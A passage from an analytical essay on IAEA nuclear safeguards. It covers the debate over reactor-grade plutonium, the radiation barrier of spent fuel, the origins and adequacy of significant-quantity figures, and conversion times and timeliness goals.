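The lack of information about composition matters because the meaning of "reactor-grade" has changed. In 1962 American officials used only two grades, and anything above 7 per cent plutonium-240 counted as reactor-grade. The intermediate fuel-grade category dates from the early 1970s. The Australian paper cites suggestions that the 1962 material would now be fuel-grade, probably towards the weapon-grade end of that range. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium…?*, called it ironic that the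 one test that seemed to settle the issue had caused so much of the controversy about it.

The test shows that plutonium outside the weapon-grade range can explode, but the public record doesn't reveal how far outside that range the material was. This makes the test weaker evidence than it first appears. To support the official conclusion, the Energy Department also cited its large database of nuclear tests and its ability to predict results from them. Those are better grounds, though nobody without a clearance can check them.

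The Department of Energy went further in 1997, in its review of what to do with surplus weapons plutonium, *Nonproliferation and arms control assessment of weapons-usable fissile material storage*. The department's position was that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon, though some combinations are less convenient or efficient than others. The passage circulates as an extract titled *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*.

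Sceptics focus on that second half. Alexander DeVolpi and George Stanford, physicists who had worked at Argonne National Laboratory, thought that official warnings exaggerated the danger. DeVolpi argued in a 1998 letter, *Immobilize Reactor Plutonium, Demilitarize Weapons Plutonium*, that burning weapons plutonium in a reactor leaves it "far less suitable for weapons". In 2015 he described the question in an American Physical Society newsletter as a long-standing dispute. Stanford, in *Bombs reprocessing and reactor grade plutonium*, dismissed "all plutonium is weapons usable" as a mantra and called the widespread fear of reactor-grade material "overblown".

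American practice gives them some support. The United States builds its weapons with weapon-grade plutonium. The Energy Department says reactor-grade material is much more radioactive, so using it would require expensive remote-handling plants and expose military personnel to more radiation. US law also forbids the use of plutonium from licensed commercial reactors in weapons. In the 1980s the government ran a programme for removing unwanted isotopes from plutonium, which suggests it did not consider all grades equally good.

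The US preference for weapon-grade plutonium does not mean that reactor-grade plutonium cannot be used in a weapon. The United States could choose weapon-grade material because it had reactors dedicated to making it. A government with only a civil power programme would have to choose between reactor-grade plutonium and none. The IAEA's direct-use category covers material that could be made into an explosive. On whether reactor-grade plutonium meets that test, the sceptics have not published anything that outweighs the judgement of people with access to the test data. Their arguments are more relevant to how much attention each grade deserves.

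The Australian paper addressed this question. It did not dispute that reactor-grade plutonium was usable and could attract some users, but complained that the argument had distracted people from plutonium close to weapon-grade. In October 1996 the spent fuel of light-water reactors under safeguards contained about 157 tonnes of plutonium. About 97 per cent of it was in the normal high burn-up range, and only about 0.8 tonnes came from fuel with very low burn-up. Even that was about a hundred times the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity.

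Fast breeder reactors could supply more such plutonium because they produce new plutonium in a surrounding "blanket" of uranium. Blanket plutonium contains around 4 per cent plutonium-240, so it is weapon-grade even though it comes from a civil plant. The wider worry is that a state could accumulate weapon-grade plutonium legally, as North Korea could have done if it had fully complied with its safeguards agreement.

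The Australian office wanted inspectors to identify low burn-up fuel, store it together where possible and check it with a higher probability of detecting a loss. It also wanted reprocessing plants to dissolve such fuel only together with ordinary spent fuel, so that nobody would hold weapon-grade plutonium on its own. Japan had already committed in principle to blending its experimental blanket plutonium in this way. Some specialists objected that grading plutonium would make reactor-grade plutonium look harmless and invite pressure to relax controls on it. But the proposal does not require any relaxation, and it would have cost little because the quantities are small. The IAEA's 2022 glossary contains no such grade.

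The opposite policy, removing reactor-grade plutonium from the direct-use category, would be a much bigger step. Based on the 1996 figures, it would have reclassified nearly all the plutonium in light-water spent fuel. If the official assessment is right, inspectors would then have given less attention to enough material for thousands of bombs.

### When the isotopes did matter

Isotopic grade had more influence on disarmament. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium. The United States originally planned to make its plutonium into mixed oxide fuel and irradiate it in reactors, which would have changed its isotopic composition. The Obama administration later preferred to dilute the plutonium with other material and bury it, because that was cheaper.

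*Dealing with Russia's concerns about the isotopics of disposed plutonium* (Lyman and von Hippel, 2016) describes the Russian reaction. President Putin objected that the buried plutonium could be recovered and made into weapon-grade material again. A spokesman for Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, said that only a change in isotopic composition was irreversible, since any chemical method could be undone. Two South Carolina senators took Putin's remarks to mean that the United States had to continue with the costly mixed oxide plant in their state.

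Russia was worried about a different kind of state from the one safeguards are designed for. The United States has a weapons industry and designs tested with weapon-grade material, so recovered plutonium of the original quality would be more useful to it than reactor-grade plutonium, and chemical separation would be a minor obstacle. For a state trying to make its first weapon, obtaining separated plutonium of any grade is the larger step.

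American advisers had put more weight on accessibility. In 1994 the National Academies recommended that the United States and Russia minimise the time surplus plutonium spent in forms readily usable in weapons. They also recommended a final form that would make it as hard to recover as the plutonium in commercial spent fuel, a benchmark that became known as the "spent fuel standard". The Academies still considered isotopes relevant, and John Holdren, who chaired the study, acknowledged that immobilising the plutonium in waste had the disadvantage of leaving its isotopes unchanged.

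### The radiation barrier

Commercial spent fuel could serve as a benchmark because its heat and radiation protect the plutonium inside it. According to the National Academies, an assembly that has just left a reactor gives off tens of kilowatts of heat, and its fission products emit penetrating radiation. Operators have to cool it, shield it and handle it remotely. A thief would need heavy equipment to survive taking an assembly and a shielded plant to extract the plutonium.

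The radiation is much less of an obstacle for a government, which can build the shielding and train the staff. Even so, the IAEA estimates that turning the plutonium in irradiated fuel into metal weapon components would take months, compared with weeks for pure plutonium oxide.

The radiation barrier weakens as spent fuel ages. *Activity decline*, from the French national institute for nuclear and particle physics (IN2P3), gives the fall in fission-product activity as a factor of 7 over ten years, 60 over a hundred years and tens of thousands within five hundred. Activity therefore falls by a factor of between eight and nine from the tenth year to the hundredth. This is close to the factor of eight expected over three half-lives of caesium-137 and strontium-90, which dominate in that period and have half-lives of about 30 years.

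Less than 1 per cent of plutonium-239 decays in a century, because its half-life is 24,000 years. A spent fuel assembly that nobody could approach when it left the reactor becomes steadily easier to handle, while most of its plutonium remains inside. Burying spent fuel does not by itself solve this problem. After about 200 years, the plutonium and other heavy elements account for more of the radioactivity than the fission products.

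The radiation barrier is also weakest around the low burn-up plutonium that a weapon-maker would most want, because fuel that has spent a short time in a reactor contains fewer fission products. The Australian paper therefore argued that inspectors should check such fuel more often than ordinary spent fuel, and suggested treating it like unirradiated plutonium.

Reprocessing immediately removes the radiation barrier. The National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023) concluded that fuel cycles with reprocessing pose greater risks of proliferation and terrorism than using fuel once and disposing of it, because the separated material is no longer uniformly mixed with highly radioactive fission products. This finding does not depend on the separated material's isotopic grade.

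At the end of 1996, about 586 tonnes of plutonium were under IAEA safeguards. Around 528 tonnes were in irradiated fuel, and about 54 tonnes were separated plutonium outside reactor cores. The separated plutonium was only 9 per cent of the total, but it amounted to more than 6,000 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008) estimated the world stock of separated plutonium at about 500 tonnes, about half of it civilian, and classed all of it as weapon-usable.

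### Mixed oxide fuel

The IAEA's treatment of fresh mixed oxide (MOX) fuel shows how closely its categories follow separation. A fresh MOX assembly is mostly uranium with a modest share of plutonium, and it looks much like an ordinary fresh fuel assembly. But the IAEA classes fresh MOX as unirradiated direct-use material, together with pure plutonium oxide, and ordinary fresh fuel as indirect-use material.

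The uranium in MOX dilutes the plutonium, but the two are different elements and can be separated chemically. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes recovering plutonium from fresh MOX as relatively straightforward and much easier than reprocessing, because the fuel is not highly radioactive. It concludes that the risk persists through every stage of MOX fabrication, including the finished fuel.

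The same reasoning applies to a claim Stanford made about the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a reprocessing plan the US government announced in 2006. The Union of Concerned Scientists had warned that the plan would separate weapons-usable plutonium from spent fuel. Stanford called this "just plain wrong", because the process always left the plutonium mixed with other elements that made it useless for weapons "without further processing". But fresh MOX also needs further processing before it can be used in weapons. The kind of processing matters, as does the amount of radiation left to obstruct it. A mixture that can be separated chemically and contains few fission products still counts as unirradiated direct-use material.

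Once MOX has been in a reactor, it becomes irradiated direct-use material, and its plutonium contains more of the heavy isotopes, with plutonium-240 typically making up 30 per cent or more. The Australian paper questioned whether inspectors would still need to check such plutonium every month after it had been separated again. It did not propose a change, and the IAEA's categories do not treat this plutonium differently.

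### Neptunium and americium

Reprocessing can also yield neptunium and americium, which the Statute does not list as nuclear material. Neptunium-237 forms in reactor fuel and can be recovered from reprocessing streams and high-level waste. Americium forms by neutron capture and by the decay of plutonium-241, so it also accumulates in stored plutonium.

The IAEA Statute allows the Board of Governors to add other fissionable materials to its list. Under the model safeguards agreement, however, an addition made after a state's agreement has entered into force applies to that state only if the state accepts it. The Board considered the proliferation potential of neptunium and americium in 1998 and 1999 and adopted a monitoring scheme with the states concerned. It may have seen this as easier than asking each state to accept a new legal definition.

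Under the scheme, the IAEA collects information about stocks of separated neptunium and americium. It also carries out flowsheet verification at plants that hold nuclear material containing either element and could separate it. Inspectors check that such a plant is operating as declared, to find out whether a state could be building up a stock unnoticed. The IAEA does not need this check for neptunium and americium that remain in spent fuel, because the radiation that protects the plutonium there also protects them.

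The scheme may have to cover more materials in future. Some advanced reactor designs depend on reprocessing, and the National Academies noted in 2023 that the fuel cycles for these designs could yield separated, potentially weapons-usable materials other than plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium. They expected the IAEA to need safeguards technology specific to these fuel cycles to detect diversion in time.

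## What a significant quantity measures and how the figures were set

The categories help the IAEA decide where to concentrate its inspectors, who also have to know how much missing material is serious. The Agency sets that amount separately for each kind of material and calls it the significant quantity (SQ). The IAEA glossary defines one SQ as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The current values are:

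| Material | One SQ | What the IAEA counts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium with less than 80 per cent plutonium-238 | 8 kg | All the plutonium, whatever its isotopes |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | Uranium-233 only |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg | Uranium-235 only |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg | Uranium-235 only; equivalent to about 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
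| Thorium | 20 tonnes | All the thorium |

The IAEA counts only the uranium-235 in enriched uranium, so one SQ is about 27 kg of uranium at 93 per cent enrichment but 125 kg at 20 per cent. Dividing a stock's total weight by 25 kg therefore overstates the number of SQs. For example, 100 kg of 20 per cent uranium would come out as four SQs, although it contains only 20 kg of uranium-235, which is less than one SQ.

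The values allow for losses, because converting and shaping nuclear material always leaves some behind as scrap and residue. A state would therefore have to divert more than it ended up with in a device. An SQ is also different from a critical mass. The 25 kg for highly enriched uranium is about half the bare-sphere critical mass of pure uranium-235, but that does not make it too little for a weapon.

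The IAEA uses SQs mainly to plan inspections. At a given plant, inspectors want to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more during a material balance period, the interval between two physical inventories. A diversion is abrupt if the whole amount is taken at once, and protracted if small amounts add up to an SQ over the period. A diversion of less than one SQ can also count as abrupt if it takes a large share of the plant's material. When planning for a whole state, analysts map the steps by which it could acquire one SQ in metal form.

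These uses make the figures influential even though the glossary that contains them has no legal status. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, James Larrimore lists SQs among the few technical parameters that largely determine how the Agency carries out safeguards. Larrimore was technical secretary of the project that wrote the IAEA's uniform inspection criteria in the late 1980s.

### Counting reactor fuel

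The mass of low enriched uranium that makes one SQ is 75 kg divided by the enrichment. For power-reactor fuel at 4.5 per cent, that gives

75 kg ÷ 0.045 = 1,667 kg of uranium

A fuel assembly for a large pressurised-water reactor contains roughly half a tonne of uranium, so three or four fresh assemblies make one SQ. Boiling-water reactor assemblies are smaller, so it takes about nine.

At 20 per cent enrichment, the same division gives 375 kg of uranium. In practice, this figure applies to material just below the 20 per cent threshold, such as HALEU at 19.75 per cent.

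Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, calculated what those 375 kg would become after further enrichment. His 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center gives 79 to 80 kg of uranium at 93.5 per cent. The result follows from a simple balance. An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so whatever enters in the feed must leave in either the product or the tails:

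product = feed × (feed enrichment − tails enrichment) ÷ (product enrichment − tails enrichment)

Enriching 375 kg of uranium from 20 to 93.5 per cent uranium-235, with tails of 0.25 per cent, yields 375 × (0.20 − 0.0025) ÷ (0.935 − 0.0025), or about 79 kg of product. This contains 74 kg of uranium-235, almost three times the 25 kg that make one SQ of highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA still counts the 375 kg as one SQ because it applies the 75 kg figure to all uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235, including depleted uranium. The share of the uranium-235 that a state could recover varies greatly over that range. The table shows the results of the same balance, again with tails of 0.25 per cent, for one SQ of three materials.

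| Starting material | Uranium in one SQ | Uranium-235 recovered in 93.5 per cent product | SQs of highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 46 kg | 1.8 |
| Reactor fuel at 4.5 per cent | 1,667 kg | 71 kg | 2.8 |
| Uranium just below 20 per cent | 375 kg | 74 kg | 3.0 |

The 75 kg figure fits natural uranium best. According to Cochran's paper, a wasteful plant that left 0.5 per cent uranium-235 in its tails would need about 11 tonnes of natural uranium to make 25 kg of highly enriched product, close to the IAEA's figure of 10 tonnes. The 75 kg figure may have arisen this way, but this is a guess. If so, it includes an allowance for uranium-235 lost during enrichment, which now also applies to material from which almost none would be lost.

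It also produces a jump at the boundary. A stock of 375 kg at 19.9 per cent is one SQ, and the same weight at 20.1 per cent is three, though crossing the line takes very little extra enrichment. Uranium below 20 per cent takes longer to turn into weapon components, which can justify treating it differently. But the IAEA already allows for that time by setting a longer deadline for detecting diversion of indirect-use material, so the larger SQ allows for it a second time.

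### The figures of 1967 and 1977

SAGSI, the advisory group that had to define the terms of the model safeguards agreement, spent several years on the problem. It identified four ideas in the safeguards objective that needed numbers: the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards. Cochran stresses that SAGSI described them as provisional guidelines, not requirements, for planning inspections and evaluating the results, and that the Agency accepted them on those terms.

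The figures for direct-use material are older than SAGSI's proposal. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, found that the IAEA had also published 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233 and 25 kg of uranium-235 as "threshold amounts", citing a 1967 United Nations report on the effects of nuclear weapons and the implications for states of acquiring them. In 1994 the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, Bruno Pellaud, confirmed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old. SAGSI therefore seems to have adopted existing estimates for these materials.

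In explaining the threshold amounts, the IAEA acknowledged that the "highly sophisticated techniques" of nuclear-weapon states could reduce them significantly, but it excluded these techniques as special cases. Thomas Shea of the IAEA wrote in 1992 that the values were for a first nuclear explosive made by a state without nuclear weapons. The values were estimates that included an allowance for losses.

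According to an NRC document, the US government had been working rather informally on similar figures. On 23 October, two days before discussions in Europe, the State Department sent a cable without the NRC's clearance. It proposed quantities of plutonium, uranium and thorium that safeguards should be able to detect, along with ranges for detection probabilities and false alarm rates. The proposals relied mainly on advice from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. No formal study supported them, nobody had rigorously checked that they were consistent with one another, and the executive branch regarded them only as desirable goals.

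The contents match the declassified document that Lyman wrote about in 2025, which would date the cable to about the time of SAGSI's work. It is unclear whether SAGSI used the American proposals. The history gives little reason to treat 8 or 25 kg as precise, because experts made a judgement in the 1960s, an advisory group endorsed it a decade later, and the IAEA has kept it since.

### Significant quantities and numbers of bombs

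Journalists and officials often treat one SQ as one bomb. In July 1994 the *New York Times* reported a claim that black-market dealers in Europe were offering up to 264 pounds (about 120 kg) of weapon-grade plutonium, which experts thought could be enough for 15 bombs. That is 8 kg per bomb, the SQ for plutonium. Arms Control Wonk's *Significant Quantities Rant* (2012) criticizes converting kilograms of plutonium, and especially highly enriched uranium, into "some arbitrary number of nuclear weapons".

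Moore also rejects two common descriptions of the SQ, as the approximate amount in one bomb, which Lyman had used in passing, and as the minimum needed for one. He is right on the current definition, under which the SQ is the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that a device could be made. But Lyman's description has an official precedent, since the IAEA had defined its threshold amounts, which had the same values, as the approximate quantity "required for a single nuclear device".

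The amount of plutonium assumed per bomb can change a political assessment. In 1994 the CIA estimated that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs. NRDC believed that this estimate relied on the old rule of thumb and that, with more sophisticated techniques, the same plutonium could make five or more. The IAEA's figure cannot settle this disagreement about what North Korea's engineers could do, because it was chosen for planning inspections in any country.

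### The call for an eightfold cut

Cochran and his NRDC colleague Christopher Paine wrote to the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, in August 1994, soon after German police had seized smuggled plutonium thought to have come from Russia. They asked him to reduce the SQs for direct-use material about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium, 1 kg of uranium-233 and 3 kg of uranium-235.

They argued first that weapons could contain much less material than the IAEA's figures implied. Cochran said he had relied on his own calculations, government documents and conversations with anonymous weapon experts, so outsiders could not fully check his lowest estimates. The case for a smaller reduction had official support, because US classification policy had begun to let government experts acknowledge that 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, was enough for a nuclear weapon.

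They also objected to the assumption that a state would be a beginner at weapon design. Safeguards apply to countries with large nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, and much of the knowledge once confined to nuclear-weapon states had since become public. When the IAEA decided how often and how thoroughly to inspect under its uniform criteria, it assumed that any state might already have the plants needed to convert diverted material for a weapon. It is hard to see why the Agency should be less cautious about a state's ability to design one.

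Cochran and Paine also thought the threshold at any one place should be well below the amount needed for a weapon, because a state could take material from several places. They considered it imprudent to raise the figures to allow for manufacturing losses, because a state could recover a significant part of the lost material. The IAEA's allowance for these losses makes the SQ larger and inspections therefore less demanding.

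They illustrated the effect with a simplified fuel fabrication plant that handles about 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg stays behind in the equipment each year, and the operator can estimate this residue only to within about 10 per cent, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. After five years it reaches 7.5 kg, close to one SQ, and the IAEA becomes seriously concerned. With an SQ of 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed one SQ in the first year, and inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and a physical clean-out four years earlier.

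The example assumes that the operator leaves the residue in place for years and that the error grows steadily, which a better measurement programme might prevent. But it shows that an SQ can influence how a plant operates, because the SQ determines when an unexplained difference becomes too large to tolerate.

The first replies came through the press. David Kyd, the IAEA's spokesman, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states", he said, adding that they set the benchmarks. Richard Garwin, who later co-wrote the *Science* article on HALEU, thought the plutonium figure should fall to 4 kg or perhaps somewhat lower. William Quirk, a weapons expert at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, saw a case for a lower number if it was economically feasible, but thought starting a public discussion mattered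 more than the exact figure.

J. Carson Mark disagreed. He accepted that sophisticated designers could use less material but doubted that terrorist groups could, and he called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". His doubt about terrorists is more relevant to guarding material against theft than to the SQ, which concerns diversion by governments. Governments have more time, money and staff than terrorist groups, and some already have advanced nuclear industries.

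In his formal answer in September 1994, Pellaud said the IAEA had reviewed its values repeatedly and each time found insufficient justification for changing them. It had considered mass, isotopes, the availability of weapons technology and "the costs of safeguards implementation", although the definition of an SQ does not mention cost. The 8 kg figure for plutonium is hard to defend as a statement of what is physically possible, since the United States has acknowledged that 4 kg is enough. It is easier to defend as a compromise between weapons risk and an inspection budget, but the IAEA would then have to define it that way.

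### The American figures

The US Department of Energy (DOE) uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. Moore attributes the gap to different assumptions about the adversary. US rules for guarding nuclear material include several other figures, some even lower. The table lists the main US figures, as Cochran and Paine reported them in 1995, beside the IAEA's values and those Cochran and Paine proposed.

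| Figure | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg | Planning inspections to detect diversion |
| Cochran and Paine's proposal | 1 kg | 3 kg | The same |
| NRC "formula quantity" | 2 kg | 5 kg | Strictest security for licensed companies |
| DOE Category I, pure metal and similar forms | 2 kg | 5 kg | Strictest security at government sites |
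| DOE Category I, other high-grade forms | 6 kg | 20 kg | The same |

The NRC's formula also covers mixtures. It adds the grams of uranium-235 to 2.5 times the combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233, and the strictest rules apply once the total reaches 5,000. The DOE figures vary with chemical form, so a site can hold more plutonium as oxide or in solution than as metal before the strictest rules apply. The IAEA has one SQ for all forms of plutonium and accounts for chemical form in its estimates of conversion time.

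These security thresholds do not prove that the SQ should be 2 kg. Guards have to protect whatever is in the building, and a regulator can set the threshold below the amount needed for a weapon to be safe. The additional cost is mostly fences, alarms and staff. Inspectors, however, have to establish by measurement that a given amount has not disappeared, and no regulation can remove the limits on measurement accuracy. A figure that is sensible for guarding a vault can therefore be unattainable as a detection goal for a plant processing tonnes of material.

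### What lower values would cost

Moore's main argument concerns the consequences of changing the figures. The IAEA tries to inspect often enough that a state cannot divert an SQ between visits. He estimates that halving the plutonium figure to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often and greatly affect the safeguards budget. Since the Agency is arguably always short of money, any change to the SQs is politically charged for its members.

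Kyd had made the same point in 1994. At the time, the IAEA spent $68 million a year on inspections and had 200 inspectors for some 1,000 facilities in 60 countries. He thought the cost could easily double if inspectors had to account for cumulative losses at lower levels. Marilyn Meigs, an executive of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, said that companies would have to refit all their facilities to measure smaller quantities, at a price nobody would pay.

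Moore's doubling is a reasonable rule of thumb for a plant that separates plutonium at a steady rate, since half an SQ takes half as long to accumulate. In a store, where the material is already present, the interval between visits depends more on the kind of material than on the SQ, so a lower SQ would mainly increase the work at each visit.

Suppose a store contains 200 sealed cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can if a full SQ has been removed. They choose cans at random, and their test always identifies an empty one. With an SQ of 8 kg, they need to check 50 cans. With 4 kg they need to check 87, and with 1 kg they need to check 180. Halving the SQ therefore increases the number of checks by about three-quarters, and cutting it to an eighth multiplies the number by 3.6. Real stores differ, but the example suggests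 that at sites with countable items, inspection effort would rise by a smaller factor than the SQ fell.

Cochran and Paine's proposal would also require inspectors to give more attention to sites with small stocks. A laboratory with 5 kg of plutonium currently has less than one SQ but would have five. Cochran and Paine accepted that inspectors would have to visit such sites more often, because a state could combine several small stocks.

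The largest difficulty is at bulk plants, where measurement errors stay the same whatever the SQ. OTA already had doubts about the accounting at large reprocessing plants, and an SQ of 1 kg would give the IAEA a goal it had even less chance of meeting. Pellaud argued that safeguards have some probability of detecting the diversion of any amount, and that this probability changes gradually instead of jumping at 8 kg. He was right, but the Agency plans its effort around one SQ, so its chance of detecting the loss of half as much is only a by-product of that planning.

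Meigs suspected that the "hidden agenda" was to shut down the reprocessing industry. Cochran openly told the *New York Times* in 1994 that the world would be better off without weapons-usable material in commerce, and in his 2005 paper he argued that non-nuclear-weapon states should not have reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger. Someone who holds that position will see a plant's inability to meet a standard as a reason to close the plant, while a government that wants to keep the plant will see it as a reason to leave the standard alone. The dispute over how many kilograms make a significant quantity is therefore partly about whether those plants should exist.

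Moore does not claim that 8 kg is safe. He sees an arguable "hole" in the system if a state can divert enough material for a weapon without the IAEA noticing, and says governments should recognise it, keep it under review and correct it if the risk becomes too great. He refers readers to a 2016 review by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko in *The Nonproliferation Review*, which compared the SQs with the categories used by several national regulators.

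They argued that the IAEA's values might leave some materials under-regulated while imposing disproportionately tight accounting on others. Correcting both kinds of error could make safeguards more effective and reduce costs, although they acknowledged drawbacks. This is more promising than cutting every figure by the same factor, because savings on the materials least useful for weapons could pay for closer attention to the most useful. Uranium enriched to just below 20 per cent is one candidate for closer attention, since one SQ of it could supply three SQs of highly enriched uranium, whereas one SQ of natural uranium could supply fewer than two.

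The IAEA could also vary the parameters between states. In 2009 Larrimore suggested redefining the natural uranium and plutonium types for states where the Agency had already concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. He wanted to account for different situations without discriminating between countries, and he writes that his suggestions "could still be taken up". Lowering the plutonium figure only for states with advanced nuclear industries would answer Cochran and Paine's objection at lower cost than lowering it for all states. But states with large nuclear programmes would have to accept the additional inspections, and they have long complained that the IAEA inspects them too much.

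## From conversion times to inspection goals

The safeguards objective is the timely detection of a diversion of one SQ or more. To decide what counts as timely, the IAEA estimates how quickly a well-prepared state could turn each form of nuclear material into the metal parts of an explosive device. It bases its deadlines for detecting a diversion on these conversion times.

### The estimates and their assumptions

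The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the same estimates as the 2001 edition.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds, in fresh MOX and other unirradiated mixtures, or in scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent; thorium | 3 to 12 months |

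Conversion times increase with the amount of work that remains. Metal only has to be shaped. An oxide must first become metal, plutonium in spent fuel needs reprocessing before that, and low enriched uranium needs further enrichment. Within the one-to-three-week range, the IAEA expects pure compounds to take closer to one week, and mixtures and scrap closer to three.

In estimating conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the state already has all the conversion and manufacturing plants it needs, has tested its processes, for example by making dummy components from a substitute material, and has built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. The estimates exclude the time needed to move the material to the conversion plant, assemble the device and complete any later steps. A country starting from nothing would therefore need far longer, possibly years.

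These assumptions are deliberately cautious because inspectors cannot see most of the preparations. A government could test dummy components without using nuclear material, so no material would be missing from the accounts until the final stage began.

The estimate for indirect-use material applies to both depleted uranium and HALEU at 19.75 per cent, although HALEU needs only a small fraction of the enrichment work. A state that held HALEU would presumably be near the three-month end of the estimate. If Kemp and colleagues are right about their 12 per cent limit, HALEU above that level would have a conversion time of weeks, like highly enriched uranium in the same chemical form.

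### Three deadlines

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its detection. The agency said this period should roughly match the conversion time wherever it could not rule out hidden plants. It then set a "timeliness detection goal" for each category of material.

| Category | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
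| Unirradiated direct-use material | 7 to 10 days as metal; 1 to 3 weeks in other forms | One month |
| Irradiated direct-use material | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Indirect-use material | 3 to 12 months | One year |

For irradiated and indirect-use material, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time. For unirradiated direct-use material, it is longer than every estimate and about three times the estimate for metal. This is probably due in part to the categories, which depend on whether material contains fission products and not on its chemical form, so metal has the same goal as scrap.

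The goals determine how often inspectors check that nobody has removed a whole SQ at once. Monthly checks would meet the goal for a store of separated plutonium. Spent fuel needs a check every three months, and fresh power-reactor fuel needs one a year. Seals and cameras make frequent checks practical, since an inspector who finds a seal intact does not have to measure the contents again.

Even if inspectors keep to this schedule, a loss can go unnoticed for almost the whole interval between checks. With monthly checks, material that disappeared at a random time would be missing for half a month on average before the next check. But a government diverting material would choose when to take it, so planners have to assume the full month.

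This schedule is the timeliness component of the IAEA's inspection goal for a plant. The other component is the quantity goal of one SQ per material balance period. Under the 2001 definition, a plant met the goal fully only when inspectors had carried out every required activity and resolved in time every anomaly involving one SQ or more. An unexplained discrepancy could therefore count against the result even if it later turned out to have an innocent explanation.

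The IAEA also had to decide how likely its checks should be to detect a loss. The 2001 glossary gives two standard detection probabilities for accountancy, 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). Repeating a 20 per cent check while the material is still missing raises the chance of detection. Three independent checks would have a 49 per cent chance of finding the loss, and ten would have an 89 per cent chance.

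The IAEA usually sets the probability of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. If it evaluated 200 material balances a year at 5 per cent, about ten would look suspicious even though no material was missing, and inspectors would have to investigate each one. A lower false alarm rate would reduce that work, but with the same measurements it would also lower the chance of detecting a real loss.

### The deadlines under State-level approaches

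The IAEA's inspection rules of the early 1990s, known as the Safeguards Criteria, treated all states alike, whatever else the agency knew about them. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme then led governments to give inspectors more information and access. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model for an additional protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement between a state and the agency.

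If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force, the IAEA may reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. This conclusion affects the deadlines because the short conversion times depend on the state already having a hidden plant. If the IAEA has good reason to believe that a state has none, it can expect that the state would have to build one before using diverted spent fuel, which would give inspectors longer to notice the loss. The 2001 glossary allowed longer timeliness goals in such states but gave no figure.

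In the early 2000s the IAEA began writing a separate plan for each state, called a State-level safeguards approach. The first were for states that had received the broader conclusion, and the IAEA has since extended the method to others. Each plan starts from the state's plausible routes to one SQ of metal. In one example from the 2022 glossary, the state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it at a declared plant without telling the IAEA, and converts the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. The analysis considers what is technically possible and involves no judgement about the state's intentions.

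Inspectors can then look for any step along a route, including reprocessing and conversion. The 2022 edition accordingly redefined detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step in such a route, for example the time from diversion to the end of the route. Two states with identical spent fuel could therefore have different detection times if only one of them had a reprocessing plant.

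The IAEA also considers six factors specific to each state. These include its fuel cycle and technical capabilities, the quality of its national accounting system, its cooperation with inspectors, and whether the IAEA can use methods such as short-notice inspections there. The IAEA maintains that it assesses these factors objectively and that the method gives neither the IAEA nor the state new rights or obligations.

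The current status of the three published goals is less clear. The chapter on safeguards approaches in the 2022 glossary has no entry for them, but it keeps the conversion times and links them to the requirements of the Safeguards Criteria. The Criteria are still the main basis for inspections in states without a State-level approach. Under a State-level approach, inspectors work towards "performance targets", such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period.

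The best evidence that the goals survived comes from a dispute with Iran. On 30 July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran by letter that the agency's timeliness goal for one SQ of highly enriched uranium was one month, and that verification of Iran's stock was overdue. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a quarterly report to the Board from that November, describes the letter. A footnote in the report equates timeliness goals with performance targets and refers to a 2014 document on State-level safeguards.

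The one-month goal was therefore still in force in 2025, as a target within the newer system. The letter dealt only with highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA would be expected to apply its strictest targets in Iran. Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003 but stopped implementing it in February 2021. In states with the broader conclusion, the deadlines may be much longer.

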